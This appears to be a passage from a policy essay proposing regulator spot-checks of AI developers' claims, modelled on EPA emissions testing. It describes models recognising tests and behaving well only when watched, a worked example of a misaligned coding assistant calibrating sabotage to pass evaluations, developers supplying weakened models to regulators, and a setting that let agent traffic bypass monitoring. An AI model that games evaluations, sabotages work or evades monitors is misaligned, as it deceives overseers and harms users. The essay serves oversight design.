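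Developers also update models after release, so a retest may describe a model that customers no longer use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Under the car rules, a certificate covers only vehicles that match the application. A similar rule could require developers to register each version, keep a copy of its weights and report any material change as a new release. Inspectors could then compare the stored copy with the one on the company's servers by computing a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one number in the weights does.

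It is harder to check from outside whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. The company controls everything between the weights and the answer, and it could serve a cheaper substitute to all its customers or only to some. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to verify the model behind a coding service, finds that existing methods either flag honest companies that have made permitted changes or miss substitutes derived from the claimed model. Its method is meant to cap the chance of wrongly flagging an honest company and to catch any substitute that differs enough from the real model, though a slightly weakened version might still get through.

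A company could also give the regulator a special version. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to undermine a government test of dangerous capabilities, such as supplying a weaker model or one trained to refuse, making little effort to bring out its abilities, and not reporting key results. Ferrara counts Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena as a defeat device, because the version that people voted on was not the one Meta released. That stretches the term a little, since the model did not have to recognise that it was being tested. The problem was also much easier to fix than Volkswagen's software, because LMArena only had to test the public version.

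EPA avoids testing specially prepared cars by borrowing cars from private owners. Similarly, an AI regulator could open an ordinary customer account without identifying itself, then compare the model's answers with those from the copy the company supplied for testing.

### Drawing lots from a short list

A government can make its choice of what to test unpredictable by holding a lottery, but it needs a list to draw from. EPA has one because manufacturers need a certificate for every test group. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* warns that the AI market's boundaries are vague unless companies have to declare themselves. Walmart, for example, might count as an AI company if developing a system for internal use is enough. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration for frontier models. A register would supply the list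 even if the government had no power to approve or reject the models on it.

Random selection could be useful even with only about five frontier developers, each of which can expect regular tests. A system card can contain dozens of results, and the regulator can't repeat them all. A company may therefore know that a test is coming without knowing which claim the regulator will check, which settings it will use or when it will run the test.

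Surprise inspections are harder to arrange than surprise tests. Charnock and colleagues think unannounced reviews would give a truer picture of normal conditions and encourage developers to keep up good practice. But companies need time to vet visitors and set up access, and they might have to pause or modify a large training run. Surprise also adds little if the company couldn't have faked the evidence even with advance notice.

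These difficulties mostly concern a company's internal systems. The regulator can buy access to a released model without notifying the company. For sensitive systems, the regulator and the company could agree on security arrangements at the start of the year, and the regulator could wait until the day it arrives to name the claim it wants to check.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

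Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests because engineers wrote software to do it, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them. Ferrara cites tests in which frontier models did better than chance at telling whether they were being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but its good results are harder to trust.

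Ferrara suggests three ways training could produce a defeat device. Models learn from text that includes a lot about tests and audits. Later training rewards answers that evaluators prefer, so it may also reward behaving well only when an evaluator is present. Developers also favour models that score well on public benchmarks. Ferrara treats this as a working assumption and concedes that results in a leading experiment vary substantially when researchers reword the prompt.

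A model can behave differently when tested without understanding what it is doing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The experimenters wanted to avoid fast-replicating organisms, so they checked replication rates during test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

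Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much it matters whether an AI can recognize a test. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it sabotages none of them. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to sabotage code once released.

- Suppose a misaligned assistant sabotages 1 per cent of all tasks, whatever the circumstances. After 1,000 clean results, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.
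- Suppose instead that it always knows when it is in a test. It sabotages nothing until release, so after 1,000 clean results the chance that it is misaligned is still one in two.
- Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and it chooses the rate of sabotage that gets the most past the company. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, after which it sabotages about ten of the customers' tasks.

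A realistic test is therefore useful even when a model is trying to game it, because the model has to limit its misbehaviour to have a chance of passing. But extra tests don't help if the model can expect an unmistakable sign of real use after its release, because it can behave perfectly until the sign appears.

EPA responded to defeat devices by altering its test cycles. Ferrara proposes a similar method for AI: testers keep the task the same, change one cue at a time and look for a jump in the results. The cues could include the wording, the apparent identity of the user and signs of monitoring. Testers could do this through a public interface, but they would miss the model's response to any cue they didn't think to change. Ferrara has not yet tested the method.

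Checking records of real use is closer to a road test. Charnock and colleagues describe a method in which AI graders review many transcripts and people inspect a smaller sample. This could show whether a model behaves worse with customers than with testers, though the regulator would have to protect customers' privacy.

Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality, or that researchers will detect scheming by examining a model's internals. Others think testing will fail against superintelligent systems and give a false sense of safety in the meantime, though Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

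Tests can establish a minimum level of ability even if a model recognises every test, because it can't fake a correct answer to a hard problem. Test recognition is a bigger problem for claims that a model behaves well or lacks a dangerous ability, because the model might hide bad behaviour or the ability during testing.

It also causes a legal problem. EPA could punish car makers for not disclosing software they had written, but a developer can't disclose behavior it doesn't know its model has. Ferrara acknowledges that the law would have to extend responsibility to devices that nobody installed. The American definition of a defeat device would be a good starting point because it doesn't depend on intent. The law could also require developers to disclose any evidence they find that a model behaves differently in tests.

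### Skill and access

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs at least "black-box" access, the ability to send a model any question and see its answer. An auditor with this access can repeat many published results and run the same test on different companies' models, but can't tell what a company intended or whether it follows good practice.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and covers several versions and settings of one system, using limited internal information. More extensive audits take months and draw on staff interviews and unredacted safety documents. At the highest level, verification is continuous and designed to detect active deception. A spot-check is closest to the lowest level, so passing one justifies only limited confidence.

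Some faults can be found only by testing inside the company. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. Retesting the public model would not have revealed this. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

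Inside access doesn't guarantee a complete answer either. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating an incident, but could not query the model involved. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

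Researchers are still working out how much access auditors need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a case study on detecting when a developer has secretly answered a different question from the one the auditor asked. The case study uses about 1,500 simple classifiers with five inputs each, so its figures may not apply to a frontier model.

The regulator also has to hire people who understand the results. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills warns that officials may become too deferential to the industry, especially when companies can pay them much more, but adds that governments can offer recruits the chance to serve the public and real authority to make decisions. Spot-checks need fewer specialists than original research because the regulator repeats a test the developer has already designed. EPA manages with a few dozen compliance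 staff, though their experience took decades to build.

### What could follow a failed test

Grundler told the European Parliament that regulators need to test vehicles in use and need the authority to follow up with enforcement. Most governments lack that authority over AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but few are binding and the developer usually assesses itself. Only two of the binding evaluation duties apply to the company that built the model, one in the European Union and one in South Korea.

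Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety law, SB 315. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a stronger system. The government would examine developers itself and accredit private verifiers, and in the final phase it would decide which verifier audits which kind of risk. It could also order an examination when it had cause, fine developers, and issue emergency orders subject to prompt court review.

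A developer can fix or withdraw a model on its own servers for every user at once, while a car recall depends on owners bringing their cars in. But the developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the regulator has to run the most important safety tests on open-weight models before they are published. After publication, the regulator can only warn users, correct the record and fine the developer.

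EPA got much of its influence over car makers from its power to withhold approval, but AI developers would object that waiting for tests slows innovation. In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin treats calls for mandatory tests and approval before release as a predictable "regulatory impulse" and looks for policies that are achievable in practice. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by testing most models after release. It could also borrow EPA's conditional certificate and let a release go ahead while a test continues, though that would not work for models with open weights.

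### Checking the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. This seriously challenges the emissions approach, which starts from the individual product. A company may replace a model within months, and some of the greatest risks may come from systems it uses internally and never sells.

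Wills proposes supervising developers roughly as governments supervise banks. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff, delay a release or require changes, without having to define every possible failure in advance. But so much discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply.

A spot-check covers much less, but it produces a figure that the company can dispute and that outsiders can reproduce if the test is public. Supervisors could use both methods, since a developer whose published scores fail a retest has probably made other mistakes in its paperwork. EPA already does this to some extent. A mismatch on individual cars can lead it to reject all of a laboratory's results.

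### A spot-check scheme for 40 releases a year

Suppose a regulator registers 40 releases in a year, including major updates. It draws six at random from the full list, then picks six more by risk, looking for new capabilities, scores just below a company's own danger threshold, or developers with past discrepancies. Twelve retests a year should be feasible for an institute as well funded as UK AISI, which studied more than 30 systems in about two years.

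One developer has misreported results for four of the 40 releases. The chance that the lottery misses all four is:

(34 × 33 × 32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.51

The regulator therefore has a 49 per cent chance of drawing at least one release with a false report. It must then detect the false report, and the last column of the table assumes that each retest does so half the time.

| Misreported releases out of 40 | Lottery draws at least one | Lottery draws and exposes at least one |
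|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 49% | 27% |
| 8 | 76% | 48% |

The six tests chosen by risk improve these odds if any of the four misreported releases shows a warning sign. If none does, the regulator can still raise the odds from 49 to 56 per cent by choosing the six risky cases first and then holding the lottery among the other 34 releases.

If false reports had a 27 per cent chance of being exposed, only a loss of more than about $740 million would deter a developer that expected to gain $200 million from them. The European Union's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would reach that amount only for a company with annual sales of about $25 billion or more. Damage to its reputation might still deter a smaller company.

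Six random tests are too few to show how common false reports are. Even if 14 of the 40 releases had false reports, the lottery would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time. Several years of results would give a better estimate.

Now suppose the lottery picks a model whose system card makes four important claims. The regulator could check them like this:

| Claim | What the regulator tests | Version | Access |
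|---|---|---|---|
| It solves 80 per cent of a set of programming tasks | The same tasks, then 300 unpublished ones of similar difficulty | The released model | An ordinary customer account |
| It deceives users in 0.5 per cent of test conversations | 3,000 conversations in the company's format and 1,000 with altered cues | The released model and the stored copy | The model's full reasoning and a sample of records from real use |
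| It is too weak at cyberattacks to reach the company's danger threshold | The company's tests and some unpublished ones | A copy with its safeguards switched off | A secure room at the company |
| Its filters block 99 per cent of harmful requests | 1,000 new requests and a week of attacks by experts | The released model with all its filters | An account that the company agrees not to ban |

The regulator would first repeat the test with the company's original settings to check whether the reported result was accurate. It would then change the settings or the questions to see how widely the result applies. A model that scores 80 per cent on the public programming tasks but 55 per cent on the unpublished ones may have learned the public questions in training. The company's reported score would then be accurate but would overstate how useful the model is on new work.

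If the claim about deception is true, the regulator should find about 15 deceptive answers in the company's format and five with altered cues. Suppose it finds 14 and 48 instead. The company described its own test accurately, but the model gives deceptive answers about ten times as often when the cues change. The regulator then has good reason to demand an explanation and look at the records from real use, although the result doesn't prove that the model recognises tests, because the altered conversations might be harder.

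The regulator would share its test data with the company, which would have two weeks to point out a mistake, such as a wrong setting. The regulator would then repeat the test with the company watching, and the second result would be final. If the discrepancy remained, the company would have to correct its system card, and the regulator would publish both figures. The regulator would also retest more of the company's claims and add the company's next release to the list of risky cases. If the company's testing process was at fault, the regulator would stop relying on any results from it until the company fixed it.

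Some of the evidence would be too sensitive to publish in full. For evaluators working inside companies, Charnock and colleagues recommend a rule that would also work here. The company may redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator should say whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

A company whose programming score was inflated would have to correct it and might be fined. If the model deceived users or its filters were weak, the company would have to fix the fault by a deadline, and the regulator could restrict the model or return customers to an earlier version in the meantime. A company that invented results would face a much larger fine and need government tests before its next release. Any company that planned to publish the model's weights would have to wait until the regulator finished the cyberattack test.
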